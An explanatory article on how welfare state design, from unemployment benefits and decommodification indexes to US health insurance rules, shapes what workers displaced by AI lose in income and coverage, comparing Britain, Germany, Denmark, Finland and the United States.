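# How welfare state design shapes the social impact of AI labor displacement

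## Welfare regimes, decommodification and the job losses to be cushioned

A welfare state is the set of public programs that support people who can't earn a living, temporarily or permanently, because they are old, ill, caring for children or out of work. Every rich country has one, but the programs differ in whom they cover, how much they pay and for how long. A person who loses a job feels those differences within weeks, and they matter more now that employers have begun to give some office work to artificial intelligence. Displacement means losing a job, or the chance to get one, because a machine or program now does the work. Governments have much more power over what displaced people live on, and whether they can still afford a doctor, than over how fast employers adopt AI.

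### Three kinds of welfare state

Most comparisons of welfare states start from a scheme that the Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen published in 1990. It sorts 18 rich democracies by welfare regime, a country's characteristic way of dividing responsibility for people's livelihoods among state, market and family. He thought ranking countries by how much they spend was a mistake, since two governments can spend the same amount and treat people very differently.

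In a liberal regime the state pays modest benefits, many of them means-tested, meaning that only households with income or savings below a limit receive them. Everyone else relies on employers' plans, private insurance and savings, all of which the tax code often subsidizes. The United States is the standard example, and Britain's cash benefits also fit the type. In *Liberal welfare states* (2022), the social policy scholars Elke Heins and Fiona Dukelow describe how, as a political side effect, the middle class buys its protection in the market and comes to see benefits as something that "we" pay for and "they" receive.

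Corporatist regimes, which many scholars call conservative, rely on social insurance. Workers qualify for benefits by contributing, and the amount depends on past earnings, so a well-paid engineer who loses a job gets more than a badly paid clerk. Germany, France, Austria and Italy are the usual examples. This design protects people's existing social and economic position well but redistributes little between rich and poor. It has also depended on the family, and wives without jobs traditionally had no entitlement of their own.

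Social-democratic regimes, such as Denmark and Sweden, offer all residents broad, tax-supported benefits and services, generous enough that the middle class has little reason to buy private alternatives. This is expensive and only works if most adults have jobs and pay taxes, so Nordic governments have treated full employment as part of the welfare state.

No country is a pure case of one welfare regime. American old-age pensions, for instance, are compulsory and redistributive, and Sweden adds earnings-related benefits to its flat-rate ones.

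### Measuring decommodification

Esping-Andersen distinguished the regimes by their degree of decommodification, meaning how far people can keep an acceptable standard of living without selling their labor. The concept rests on the idea that workers bargain from a weaker position than sellers of ordinary goods. A manufacturer can leave washing machines in the warehouse until the price recovers, but a worker who holds out for a better wage soon can't pay the rent. Benefits that cover the rent reduce this pressure to different degrees in different countries, but nowhere remove it completely. The concept suits displacement fairly well, since employers have stopped buying the displaced worker's labor.

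Esping-Andersen built the index from three cash programs as they stood in 1980: old-age pensions, sickness benefit and unemployment benefit. For unemployment benefit there were four measurements per country:

- the replacement rate, meaning benefit income as a share of previous earnings, over the first 26 weeks
- the qualifying period, or how many weeks a person must have worked beforehand
- the number of waiting days before payment starts
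- the duration, or how many weeks the benefit can last

A country got one, two or three points on each measurement, depending on how it compared with the average of the 18. The replacement rate counted double, because Esping-Andersen thought it mattered most to anyone choosing between work and benefit. The last step was to multiply the sum by coverage, the share of the labor force that the program protects:

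score = (2 × replacement + qualifying period + waiting days + duration) × coverage

A country can score at most 15. Sickness benefits are scored the same way. Pension scores use the replacement rates for the minimum and standard pensions, the years of contributions required, and the share of the cost that individuals pay. Means-tested programs receive a coverage figure of 50%, regardless of how many people they actually cover.

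Clare Bambra, a social policy researcher then at Sheffield Hallam University, recalculated the index with data for 1998 and 1999 and published some of the raw figures in *Cash Versus Services* (Bambra 2005). Britain's unemployment benefit replaced 16% of a standard worker's pay, required 104 weeks of earlier work, began after three days and lasted 26 weeks. It scored 6 points, which fell to 4.6 after adjusting for 77% coverage. Germany's benefit replaced 37% of pay and Denmark's 60%. In Bambra's data, both countries required 52 weeks of work, had no waiting days and paid for 52 weeks. Both scored 11 points because the index's three-step scale gave the two replacement rates the same score. After the coverage adjustment, Germany scored 9.2 and Denmark 9.1, although the benefit replaced a much larger share of a laid-off worker's pay in Denmark.

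Esping-Andersen defined the middle of his three regimes as a band one standard deviation wide around the average. In *Decommodification and the Worlds of Welfare Revisited*, Bambra pointed out that this method can only produce three groups, so it isn't evidence that three exist. She also found addition errors. Japan's three program scores for 1980 sum to 22.3, not the published 27.1, and the American total should have been 14.2, not 13.8. Correcting these sums lowers the bottom of the middle band from 23.4 to 23, which moves Britain (23.4) and Ireland (23.3) from the liberal group to the middle group, alongside Germany and France.

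On the 1980 figures, Britain's place among the liberal countries depended on an arithmetic error. The label fits later Britain better. In Bambra's update Britain scores 15.4, well inside the low group and near the bottom of the rich world for cash support. The scores only rank countries against each other, so the fall doesn't prove that British governments cut benefits by a third. Denmark moved into the middle group in the same update, and Bambra concluded that the data no longer supported the three-way division.

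That verdict covers only part of the scheme, because Bambra didn't recalculate Esping-Andersen's measures of how benefits rank people socially or how provision is split between public and private. The regime names are still useful shorthand for real differences in who qualifies, what the benefit depends on and who pays. They are a poor guide to how a particular person would fare in a particular country, which depends on the rules of the program itself. The index also omits much that matters to displaced workers, including employment protection (rules that make dismissal slower or more expensive) and active labor market policy (public spending on training, job search help and subsidized work).

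### The missing piece: health care

Esping-Andersen's 1990 classification of welfare states used cash benefits alone. Its largest omission is health care, the biggest service that welfare states deliver. In *Worlds of Welfare and the Health Care Discrepancy* (2005), Bambra argued that this gives a distorted picture of welfare states, and in *Cash Versus Services* she set a health care index beside the cash index for the same 18 countries. Health care decommodification is the extent to which people's access to care is independent of their position in the market.

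The health index combines private health spending as a share of national income, private hospital beds as a share of all beds, and the share of the population that the public system covers. Bambra scored each of the two measures of private provision from one to three, added the scores, and multiplied the sum by coverage, with full coverage counting as 10. Britain got the maximum of 60, with private spending at 1.0% of national income, 3.7% of hospital beds private, and public coverage for everyone. The United States got 9, with private spending at 7.5% of national income, 81.6% of beds private, and public coverage for 45% of people.

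Bambra made the two indexes comparable by expressing each country's score as a percentage of the total for all 18 countries, so an average country scores about 5.6 on either. The table also gives the unadjusted cash scores, including the 1980 scores as Esping-Andersen published them.

| Country | Cash index, 1980 | Cash index, 1998–99 | Cash, % of 18-country total | Health care, % of 18-country total |
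|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13.8 | 14.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Britain | 23.4 | 15.4 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| Germany | 27.7 | 27.7 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Denmark | 38.1 | 29.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Finland | 29.2 | 34.6 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Sweden | 39.1 | 34.7 | 7.5 | 7.3 |

The countries now fall into five clusters. Finland, Norway and Sweden score high on both cash and care, while the United States, Japan and Australia score low on both. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland score better on cash than on care, and Britain, Ireland and New Zealand score better on care than on cash. Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France and Italy are near the average on both.

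Britain's cash benefits are nearly as meagre as America's, but its health service treats all residents, largely free of charge, whether or not they work. A worker laid off in Ohio and one laid off in Yorkshire could both see their incomes collapse, and only the American would also have to worry about health insurance. This gap has not closed since the 1990s. Of the five English-speaking countries that Heins and Dukelow compared in 2022, the United States was the only one without a tax-financed public health system, and private payers covered around 45% of its health spending.

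The health index is rough, and part of what it measures isn't relevant to displacement. Half of Germany's hospital beds were private in 1998, which lowers its score, but hospital ownership doesn't determine whether an unemployed patient gets treated. Bambra also had no figures on private beds for Ireland, the Netherlands or Switzerland and used the European Union average instead. Coverage is the component that matters for job loss, and the United States is an outlier on it.

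A welfare regime therefore affects a displaced worker through both income and health care, and it can protect one without protecting the other. Politics is a third channel, through which workers affect the state in turn. When Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s, he wanted to win workers' loyalty to the state and draw them away from the socialists. The design of benefits may still affect how voters respond to economic shocks. Most voters have a stake in defending a system that almost everyone uses, whereas a system that serves only the poor can set taxpayers against recipients. Researchers can observe the effects in support for anti-establishment parties, turnout, and trust in institutions.

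### How much work AI has displaced so far

By the official statistics, there is little job loss to cushion. HRD America reported in December that US payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. It was a weak month, but unemployment stood at 4.0%, far from mass joblessness.

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count includes only announced cuts, so it misses hiring freezes, openings that never appear, and teams that shrink as people leave. Using its own model, Goldman estimated a net drag of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

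The count can also err in the other direction. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm tracks announced layoffs, said that money for the lost roles is going to AI whether or not AI does the work. A worker laid off to fund data centers has in one sense lost a job because of AI, but no program has taken over the tasks. The firm's monthly numbers also vary widely. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, and for 1,265 in October. Changes in how companies explain layoffs probably account for part of the difference.

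Meanwhile, data center construction has increased employment in the building trades. Goldman estimates that jobs in the affected trades are 319,000 above their normal trend since 2022. That work ends when the buildings are finished, and laid-off graphic designers are unlikely to get much of it.

The clearest sign of displacement is among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026, and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of young people employed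 in the most exposed occupations fell about 11%, while the number in the least exposed grew about 10%.

It is still unclear how much of this AI has caused. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) calls the patterns descriptive. The gap remains after excluding technology firms or adjusting for interest rates and remote work, which rules out the most obvious rival explanations, but it shrinks after adjusting for education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI came into wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. However, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, points to other researchers who have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain. It seems fair to treat the effect as real but its size as uncertain.

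In August, Goldman's analysts similarly reported that hiring headwinds were visible in the data but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). By late October, a Goldman memo described the effect spreading from technology into finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

### Exposure is not job loss

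Much larger numbers also circulate, but most of them measure occupations' exposure to AI rather than lost jobs. Researchers estimate how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, or look at how people already use AI for those tasks, and then match the result to employment records. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* surveys this approach. Workers in a highly exposed occupation may be laid off, or they may do the same job faster.

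In the Stanford data, employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. It held steady or rose, above all for experienced workers, in occupations where they mostly use it as an aid. Older workers kept their jobs in the same exposed occupations where employment fell among younger ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this is because language models are good at knowledge that people have already written down, which is most of what a recent graduate brings to a first job, and weaker at what people learn on the job.

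In June 2026 Goldman raised its estimate of the share of US jobs that generative AI could displace to over 9%, or 15 million, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). That is about seventy times the layoffs the bank had counted by October. The forecast could still prove right, or too low, because a quarter of US workplaces use AI so far and the technology is improving quickly. But because these losses are still a forecast, no one can yet study how a welfare state treated the people affected.

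### What earlier shocks can show about AI

Most of the useful evidence on cushioning comes from other kinds of job loss, because studies of what a layoff does to a household follow the same people for years, and the workers in Goldman's count lost their jobs too recently for that. Statistical offices have recorded ordinary layoffs for decades, and these records show how much of the lost pay a country's benefits replace, whatever the cause of the layoff. Industrial robots and import competition are closer parallels for the political effects. Both removed particular kinds of work from particular places over a decade or more, and people there have since voted in several elections.

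AI may depart from these precedents in at least three ways. First, it reaches well-paid workers. Robots took over tasks on factory floors, while Goldman's list of affected work includes marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology, where some jobs pay far more than production work. Many benefit systems were not designed for such workers, and neither was the index, whose pension scores are based on a production worker earning average wages. A flat-rate or capped benefit replaces a smaller share of higher earnings, so a country can protect the average worker well and still leave a software developer unable to pay the mortgage.

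Employers may also cut hiring before they cut jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the shortfall among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, with little sign of extra departures. Unemployment insurance pays time-limited benefits to people who worked or contributed long enough before losing a job, and a graduate who never got a first job has no such record. In the 1998–99 data, the qualifying period was one year of work in Germany and Denmark and two years in Britain. A country could score well on every part of the decommodification index even if its unemployment insurance paid these graduates nothing.

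Finding another job may be harder too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported Goldman's estimate that finding new work takes about five weeks longer, with workers aged 35 and over most affected. This is consistent with the Stanford finding that experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs, since a group can lose few jobs and still struggle to replace them. AI is probably not unusual here, because Goldman saw the same lasting damage in forty years of earlier technological change. Five more weeks of searching cost a family much more where benefits stop after a few months than where they run for a year or two.

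## What a lost job costs a household in Britain, Germany, Denmark and Finland

Bedük, Fasang and colleagues (2025), in *Insurance against risk?*, tracked household incomes from the year before a job loss to five years after it. They used tax and benefit registers for Denmark and Finland and long-running household surveys for Germany and Britain. Britain represents the liberal regime, Germany the corporatist one, and Denmark and Finland the social-democratic one. The newest data are from 2018, so generative AI caused none of these job losses.

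### Who counts as a job loser

In this study, people count as having lost a job if they work at least five months in one year and are unemployed for at least three months of the next, which excludes anyone who finds new work within a few weeks. The surveys don't record mass layoffs, so people whose plant closed can't be separated from people whose contract ran out.

The study covered only employees aged 25 to 55. This is standard practice, but it leaves out two groups that matter for studying displacement by AI. Workers in their early twenties show the clearest signs of displacement so far, and the self-employed include many of the illustrators and translators who compete with AI programs.

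The data cover 1991 to 2018 for Germany and Denmark and 1997 to 2018 for Finland. The British data stop in 2008 because the survey that replaced the old one doesn't record yearly incomes. The British results therefore predate Universal Credit, now the country's main means-tested benefit for people of working age.

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They took the change in job losers' income since the year before the job loss and subtracted the change over the same years among people who never lost a job:

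cost = (change in job losers' income) − (change in other people's income)

If job losers' household income falls by €3,000 while other households gain €1,000, the estimated cost is €4,000, or 10% of a previous income of €40,000. The subtraction removes general trends such as inflation or a recession, but not differences between the two groups of people. In Germany, job losers had ranked, on average, at the 40th percentile of earnings in the year before, and the comparison group at the 61st. Some job losers might have fallen behind anyway, and Bedük and colleagues don't claim that their estimates are causal.

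### The first year and the next four

In the first year, household income after taxes and benefits fell by 17% in Britain and by 5 to 6% in the other three countries. Danish households had recovered by the third year and British households by the fourth. In Germany and Finland, the loss grew in the second year before it shrank, and income was still down 1 to 2% in the fifth.

Over five years, the income loss averaged 6.2% a year in Britain, 4.7% in Finland, 3.9% in Germany and 0.3% in Denmark. The five-year total was about 31% of one year's income in Britain, 24% in Finland, 20% in Germany and less than 2% in Denmark.

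The five-year averages are too uncertain to firmly separate Britain from Germany or Finland. The British sample contains only 1,117 job losers, and given the margin of error, the true average loss could be anywhere from zero to about 13%. Survey respondents also tend to forget or omit benefits, which makes losses look larger in Britain and Germany, where the data come from surveys. This might explain part of the gap between Britain and the Nordic countries, but it is a weaker explanation for the gap between Britain and Germany.

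The finding that households recover also depends on the method. An earlier version of the paper, *Insurance against risk?* (2023), covered the same countries and period but used an event study. It found fairly persistent household losses of around 9 to 13% of previous earnings, with Britain worse off only in the short term. Both versions find that Britain starts badly, but only the later one finds that households eventually recover, so the recovery deserves less confidence.

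### New jobs replace most of the lost pay

Bedük and colleagues divide the cushioning into market, household and state compensation. They calculate these from the percentage falls, compared with the year before, in the person's own earnings, household income before taxes and benefits, and household income after them. In Germany the falls were 28.6%, 13.2% and 3.9%. The resulting measures differ slightly from the share of lost earnings that each source replaces, which is how the paper's captions describe them.

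- Market compensation is 100 minus the loss in own earnings. For Germany that is 71.4, the percentage of their old earnings that job losers still made.
- Household compensation is the loss in own earnings minus the loss in household income before taxes and benefits, or 28.6 − 13.2 = 15.4 points.
- State compensation is the household's loss before taxes and benefits minus its loss after them, or 13.2 − 3.9 = 9.3 points.

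What remains, 3.9%, is the fall in the household's final income. The four numbers add up to 100.

| Average over five years | Germany | Denmark | Finland | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market compensation | 71.4 | 82.2 | 81.1 | 69.0 |
| Household compensation | 15.4 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 20.0 |
| State compensation | 9.3 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Income still lost | 3.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 6.2 |

The Finnish column adds up to more than 100. The losses in the same paper imply a household figure of 6.8 rather than 9.4, which would bring the total to 100.

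Most household compensation is arithmetic rather than extra earnings by a partner. If two partners earn the same and one loses 30% of their pay, the household loses 15%, and the formula records 15 points of compensation although the other partner has earned nothing extra. Increases in other members' earnings were negligible in Denmark and Finland but substantial in the later years in Britain and Germany. The Danish figure is low partly because job losers there were more likely to have no other earner at home than those in Britain or Germany. The supplementary data to *Insurance against risk?* put the share at half in Denmark, 39% in Britain and 30% in Germany.

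State compensation includes benefits and lower tax bills. Market compensation is mostly pay from new jobs, but because incomes are yearly totals, the first-year figure may include some pay from the old job.

With those qualifications, earnings from a new job provide most of the cushion against lost income in all four countries, and over five years they offset at least seven times as much of the loss as everything the state does. In the first year, 60 to 77% of job losers, depending on the country, had paid work for at least five months, usually at lower pay than before. By the fifth year the share was 90 to 93% in Denmark and Finland, but only about 74% in Germany. Danes returned to work fastest, while Finns took longer and found better-paid jobs. Britons returned to worse pay, and in the first year they earned only 51% of what they had before, compared with 60 to 70% in the other three countries.

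The state's contribution comes early. In Denmark and Germany it was worth 15 to 16 points in the first year, then halved within two years as people found work or used up their insurance. In Britain it stayed between 3 and 7 points throughout and was statistically distinguishable from zero only in the first year. The small five-year averages therefore understate how much benefits can support households in the months before a new salary starts, though Britain's benefits supported them poorly in that period.

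Britain had the lowest benefits and the weakest job protection of the four countries, and its job losers recovered less of their pay than those in the other three. This doesn't refute the common argument that low benefits push people back to work, because the countries differ in other ways and studies within countries do find an effect. A review by the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS, 2025), a London research institute, reports that each extra month of benefit entitlement typically keeps people out of work for just under a week longer. Bedük and colleagues suggest that the extra time helps people find a better-matched job, which could explain the Finnish pattern. But most studies in the IFS review find no such gain, and some find slightly lower pay afterwards, so the Finnish advantage may have another cause.

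### If AI makes the next job harder to find

The recovery in the study depends on employers still wanting roughly the skills the job losers have. A typist whose firm closes can apply to another firm, but if AI has reduced the demand for typists everywhere, the typist has to change occupation or accept lower pay.

A ten-point fall in market compensation would exceed the state's average contribution in each of the four countries. The comparison is rough, because the percentages refer to different totals and benefits would rise automatically as more people stayed on them. Still, it shows how much households rely on the labor market to replace lost income. Germany and Finland had a mild version of this problem in the second year, when re-employment stalled, support from the state and other household members fell, and household losses grew.

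Unemployment benefits protect people better against a slow return to work than against a badly paid one. They replace some income while a person searches, for as long as the entitlement lasts. Once the person accepts a job at 70% of the old salary, the benefit stops, and the state offsets the 30% pay cut only through lower taxes and any means-tested help for low earners. British workers who lost their jobs already had this problem, but their partners' earnings made up for much of the loss. Partners' earnings would help less if AI displaced both people at once, as it could when they have similar office jobs.

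### What benefits pay on the average wage and on twice that

Most people in Bedük's study earned less than average, so it provides little evidence about the well-paid office workers whom AI also affects. The benefit rules show what benefits each country gives someone who earned twice the average wage.

Britain's contributory unemployment benefit does not depend on previous earnings. The government's *Proposed benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027* puts Jobseeker's Allowance, which goes to people who have paid enough National Insurance contributions, at £95.55 a week from the age of 25, or about £414 a month. It lasts up to 182 days, for a maximum of just under £2,500. The IFS calculated that the previous year's rate, £92.05, was worth 12% of average earnings, which makes it 6% for someone earning twice the average. Britain added an earnings-related supplement in 1966 but abolished it in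 1982.

After six months, only means-tested support remains. Universal Credit pays a single person aged 25 or over a standard allowance of £424.90 a month, with additions for rent and children. Jobseeker's Allowance counts as income for Universal Credit, according to the government's guide to *new style jobseekers allowance*, so a claimant can't receive both in full. Savings above £6,000 reduce Universal Credit by £4.35 a month for each £250, and anyone with more than £16,000 gets none. Jobseeker's Allowance ignores savings and a partner's income. A well-paid developer with £20,000 in savings would therefore get £414 a month for six months, then nothing until the savings fell to £16,000.

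Germany ties the benefit to previous pay. In the rules that Bedük and colleagues describe for around 2020, it replaces 60% of earnings, or 67% for parents of dependent children, for up to 12 months. These rates apply to pay after standard deductions for tax and social contributions, so the benefit is less than 60% of gross salary. Earnings count only up to a ceiling of around €7,000 a month in 2020, roughly 1.6 times the average wage. *Berechnungsgrundlagen in der Sozialversicherung für das Kalenderjahr 2026*, an official Berlin list of social insurance thresholds, gives a ceiling of €8,450 a month for 2026. A manager earning €10,000 a month therefore pays no contributions on the last €1,550 and gets no benefit for it.

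Denmark's headline rate is the highest of the three, but most office workers would get a smaller share of their pay. The supplement gives the rate as 90% of earnings (the main paper gives 80%), with a maximum benefit of 52% of the average wage, around 220,000 kroner a year or 18,400 a month. At a 90% rate, a worker reaches that maximum at 58% of the average wage, and everyone who earns more gets the same amount. The average earner gets 52% of previous pay and someone on twice the average gets 26%, for up to two years. The insurance is voluntary, so a Dane who never joined a fund gets none of it.

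| | Share of pay replaced, average wage | Share of pay replaced, twice the average wage | Longest duration | Most it can pay, in months of old pay (average wage / twice the average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2026–27 | 12% | 6% | 6 months | 0.7 / 0.4 |
| Germany, around 2020 | 60% | about 50% | 12 months | 7 / 6 |
| Denmark, around 2020 | 52% | 26% | 24 months | 12.5 / 6 |

The German percentages refer to take-home pay and the other two to gross pay, so only large differences are meaningful. For a worker on the average wage, Denmark and Germany are about equally generous each month, but Denmark pays for twice as long. For a worker on twice the average wage, Germany pays about twice as much each month, and Denmark catches up only if the person is unemployed for the full two years. Social-democratic Denmark therefore protects well-paid workers less well in the first year than corporatist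 Germany. Finland is in between. It replaces 45% of each additional euro earned up to about 84% of the average wage, and 20% of each euro above that.

Goldman's extra five weeks of job searching cost nearly 10% of a year's earnings in lost pay. At these rates, while benefits last, a British worker on the average wage would still lose 8.5% of a year's pay, a Dane 4.6% and a German 3.8%. In Britain the benefit has often run out by that point in the search. The IFS found that between 2012 and 2019, 60% of newly unemployed Britons were still out of work after six months, and 42% after a year.

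The British government plans to replace Jobseeker's Allowance with a new unemployment insurance. It would pay the higher rate that some people with health conditions now get, about £146 a week at 2026–27 rates. That is over 50% more than Jobseeker's Allowance, but only 19% of average earnings, and under 10% of earnings for someone on twice the average. With a limit of 12 months instead of six, the benefit would last through just over half of spells out of work, compared with about a third now. As of 23 November, ministers had still not decided who would qualify, according to a written answer in UK Parliament's *Employment and Support Allowance* (2026).

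The United States has no single benefit amount to compare with these, because each state makes its own rules. Nearly all states tie the benefit to earnings, as Germany does, but it runs out about as quickly as in Britain. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) gives the current standard as up to 26 weeks. Earlier studies cited by Bedük and colleagues found that American household income fell 28% in the first year after a job loss. Those studies defined job loss differently, and one of them found a British loss of only 10%, so the 28% isn't comparable with the 17% for Britain. It does suggest that American households have had less protection than those in any of the four countries here.

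## United States: health insurance that ends with the job

Americans who are laid off can lose their health insurance along with their pay, because employers are the largest source of coverage for people under 65. In 2026 the average family plan costs $28,303 a year, of which the worker pays $7,471 and the employer pays $20,832, according to *Private Insurance*, a summary by the health policy research organization KFF. Household income statistics usually leave out the employer's share, so they don't show when a family loses it.

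### Where a laid-off worker can get cover

A laid-off worker can keep the old plan at full price, buy a plan on a public marketplace, enroll in Medicaid if the household's income is low enough, or go uninsured.

A federal law known as COBRA gives laid-off workers the right to keep their employer's health plan for up to 18 months if they pay the whole premium plus 2%, according to the Department of Labor's *FAQs on COBRA Continuation Health Coverage for Workers*. At average prices, a family pays $28,869 a year, or $2,406 a month, nearly four times what the worker paid before. A single person pays about $833 a month, based on the average annual premium of $9,804 from KFF's survey of employers, cited in *Employer-sponsored health insurance family premiums now average over $28,000* (Levin-Scherz, 2026).

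COBRA applies to private employers with 20 or more workers and to state and local governments. Many states have similar laws for smaller firms. If a company stops offering any health plan, there is usually no coverage to continue, so workers whose employer has gone out of business often can't use COBRA. Eligible workers have 60 days to decide whether to enroll, and coverage is retroactive to the day the old plan ended. A family can therefore wait several weeks and enroll only if someone falls ill, but it then owes the back premiums.

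The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created marketplaces where people without employer coverage can buy private plans. Insurers there can't refuse applicants or charge them more because they are ill. People who lose job-based coverage have a 60-day window to enroll, and their new coverage can start on the first day of the next month. Some employers pay for a few months of COBRA as part of severance, and the Department of Labor warns that this subsidy may last longer than the enrollment window.

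Most marketplace buyers get a tax credit, which the government usually pays straight to the insurer:

credit = price of the benchmark plan − (required percentage × household income)

The benchmark is the second-cheapest plan in the middle ("silver") tier. For 2027, the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-26* (2026) sets the share of income a household must pay toward that plan at 2.15% for those below 133% of the federal poverty line, rising to 10.22% for those between 300% and 400%. Households above 400% get no credit. *ACA marketplace 2027* (Sprung, 2026) gives that cutoff as $63,840 for one person and $132,000 for a family of four.

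Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, is free or nearly free. In the 40 states that expanded it under the Affordable Care Act, and in Washington, DC, adults qualify with incomes up to 138% of the poverty line. For a family of four that is now $3,795 a month. In the other ten states, which include Texas and Florida, the typical limit for parents is 33% of the poverty line, and most adults without dependent children can't enroll however poor they are (Tolbert, Cervantes and colleagues, 2026, *Key Facts about the Uninsured Population*).

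### One family before and after a layoff

In a hypothetical couple with children aged 8 and 11, one parent earns $90,000 a year as a graphic designer and insures the family through work. The other earns $30,000 in a part-time job without insurance. The designer's employer lays her off on December 31, 2026, and she gets unemployment benefits of $400 a week for 26 weeks. This amount is an assumption because each state sets its own. The household's income drops from $10,000 a month to $4,233.

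| | Premium per month | Share of that month's income |
|---|---|---|
| Before the layoff, employer plan | $623 | 6% |
| COBRA | $2,406 | 57% |
| Marketplace benchmark plan, if she finds a job at her old salary after six months | $636 | 15% |
| Marketplace benchmark plan, if she finds no job in 2027 | $72 | 2% |

The two marketplace prices differ because the credit depends on household income for the whole calendar year, as the government's guide *People with coverage through a job* explains. If a parent starts a new job in July, the family's 2027 income is $85,400, or 259% of the poverty line, and the family owes 8.9% of its income in premiums. Without a new job, its income is $40,400 and it owes 2.15%. At these incomes the children could probably move to CHIP, the public program for children, but the parents' premium would stay the same because the percentage applies to total household income.

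In January the couple has to guess which case will apply, and since 2026 a wrong guess can cost more. If the family pays $72 a month and the designer starts work in July, it will have received about $3,380 too much in credits by then. Earlier law capped what most households had to repay, but the 2025 tax and spending law removed the caps (Current Federal Tax Developments, *Technical Analysis of IRS Fact Sheet 2025-10*, 2025), so the family would owe the full amount with its next tax return.

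If she is still out of work in July, the benefit stops and the family lives on $2,500 a month. The parents now qualify for Medicaid in an expansion state but not in Texas, where they can keep the $72 plan until December. The next year, the part-time salary alone leaves the Texas family below the poverty line. The marketplace gives credits only to households above that line, so the parents have no subsidized option. Researchers call this the coverage gap.

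The problem for households with higher salaries is that they may have already earned too much that year to qualify for subsidies. Suppose a software developer who makes $160,000 a year is the sole earner in a family of four and loses the job at the end of October 2027. The family has already earned $133,333, which is over the income limit for the entire year, so it must pay full price for marketplace insurance in November and December with no salary coming in. Severance pay counts as income too. In Pennsylvania, full price averaged $881 a month per person in 2026 for marketplace customers with incomes between 400% and 500% of the poverty line, according to *2026 Average Premium Increase by Income Level* (2026), a chart from Pennie, the state's marketplace.

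Goldman estimates that finding work takes five extra weeks after an AI layoff, which would add about $2,800 to a family's COBRA bill. An employed family would pay about $720 in premiums over the same weeks.

### What changed in 2026

The Pennsylvania customers who paid $881 had paid $381 a year earlier. From 2021 to 2025, Congress offered larger premium tax credits and removed the income limit of 400% of the poverty line. The larger credits expired at the end of 2025, just as benchmark premiums rose 26%. KFF reports that the average marketplace customer's monthly payment rose 58%, from $113 to $178. Premiums will rise another 13% on average for 2027.

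Marketplace enrollment fell from 22.1 million people in 2025 to 19.2 million in February 2026, according to KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026). The Trump administration attributes the drop to its efforts against fraud, but the higher prices are a more convincing explanation for most of it. KFF's *Individual Market Enrollment Continues to Fall Through Mid-2026* notes that enrollment fell in every state except New Mexico, which had used state money to replace the expired federal credits. By June the wider individual market, which is mostly marketplace plans, had lost 4.6 million of its 25.2 million customers.

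Not all of these people found other insurance. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, surveyed 7,362 adults aged 19 to 64 between May and July 2026 and found 11.2% uninsured, up from 8.9% in 2024. Steinzor (2026), in *Uninsured Rate Rises to 11.2% as Coverage Erodes Before Medicaid Cuts*, reports that another 12% had gone without insurance at some point in the year. A further 23% were underinsured, meaning their out-of-pocket costs or deductible (the amount they pay before the plan does) were high relative to their income.

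The government's own survey shows a less clear increase. Briones and Cohen (2026), in *Health Insurance Coverage*, estimate that 12.6% of adults aged 18 to 64 were uninsured between February and June 2026. That is a percentage point more than in 2025, but within the margin of error. The two surveys start from different years, but the government series also shows a rise since its low of 10.9% in 2023. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the uninsured rate has risen, though the size of the increase is less certain.

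Unemployment stayed low throughout, so layoffs, from AI or otherwise, can't account for much of this. Congress made the main alternative to employer insurance more expensive before many people had lost jobs to AI.

A layoff can also make a family underinsured, even if it keeps the same plan. One of the Commonwealth Fund's tests for underinsurance is a deductible of at least 5% of household income, according to *Uninsured rates are rising in the U.S., and underinsurance is common* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). A $4,000 deductible is 3% of the designer's family income before the layoff and 10% of its income in a year without a new job.

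Young workers, unlike older ones, can stay on a parent's plan until they turn 26. This helps graduates who never found a first job and so have no employer plan to continue, provided that a parent is insured. The protection is far from complete, since 16% of people aged 19 to 34 had no insurance in the Commonwealth Fund's survey.

### Medicaid from January 2027

Under the same 2025 law, most adults covered by the Medicaid expansion must show 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work program, or at least half-time study, from January 2027. A monthly income of $580, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage, also satisfies the rule. States must check expansion adults' eligibility every six months instead of every year. Steinzor reports projections of a net loss of 11.5 million Medicaid enrollees over the next decade.

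Parents of children aged 13 or under are exempt from the work requirement, so the designer's family would keep its coverage, but a single 45-year-old copywriter in the same position might lose it. Applicants have to show that they met the requirement in at least the month before they apply, and looking for work on their own doesn't count. Someone who lives on savings for half a year while applying for jobs could therefore be refused. Anyone the state refuses for this reason also becomes ineligible for marketplace credits.

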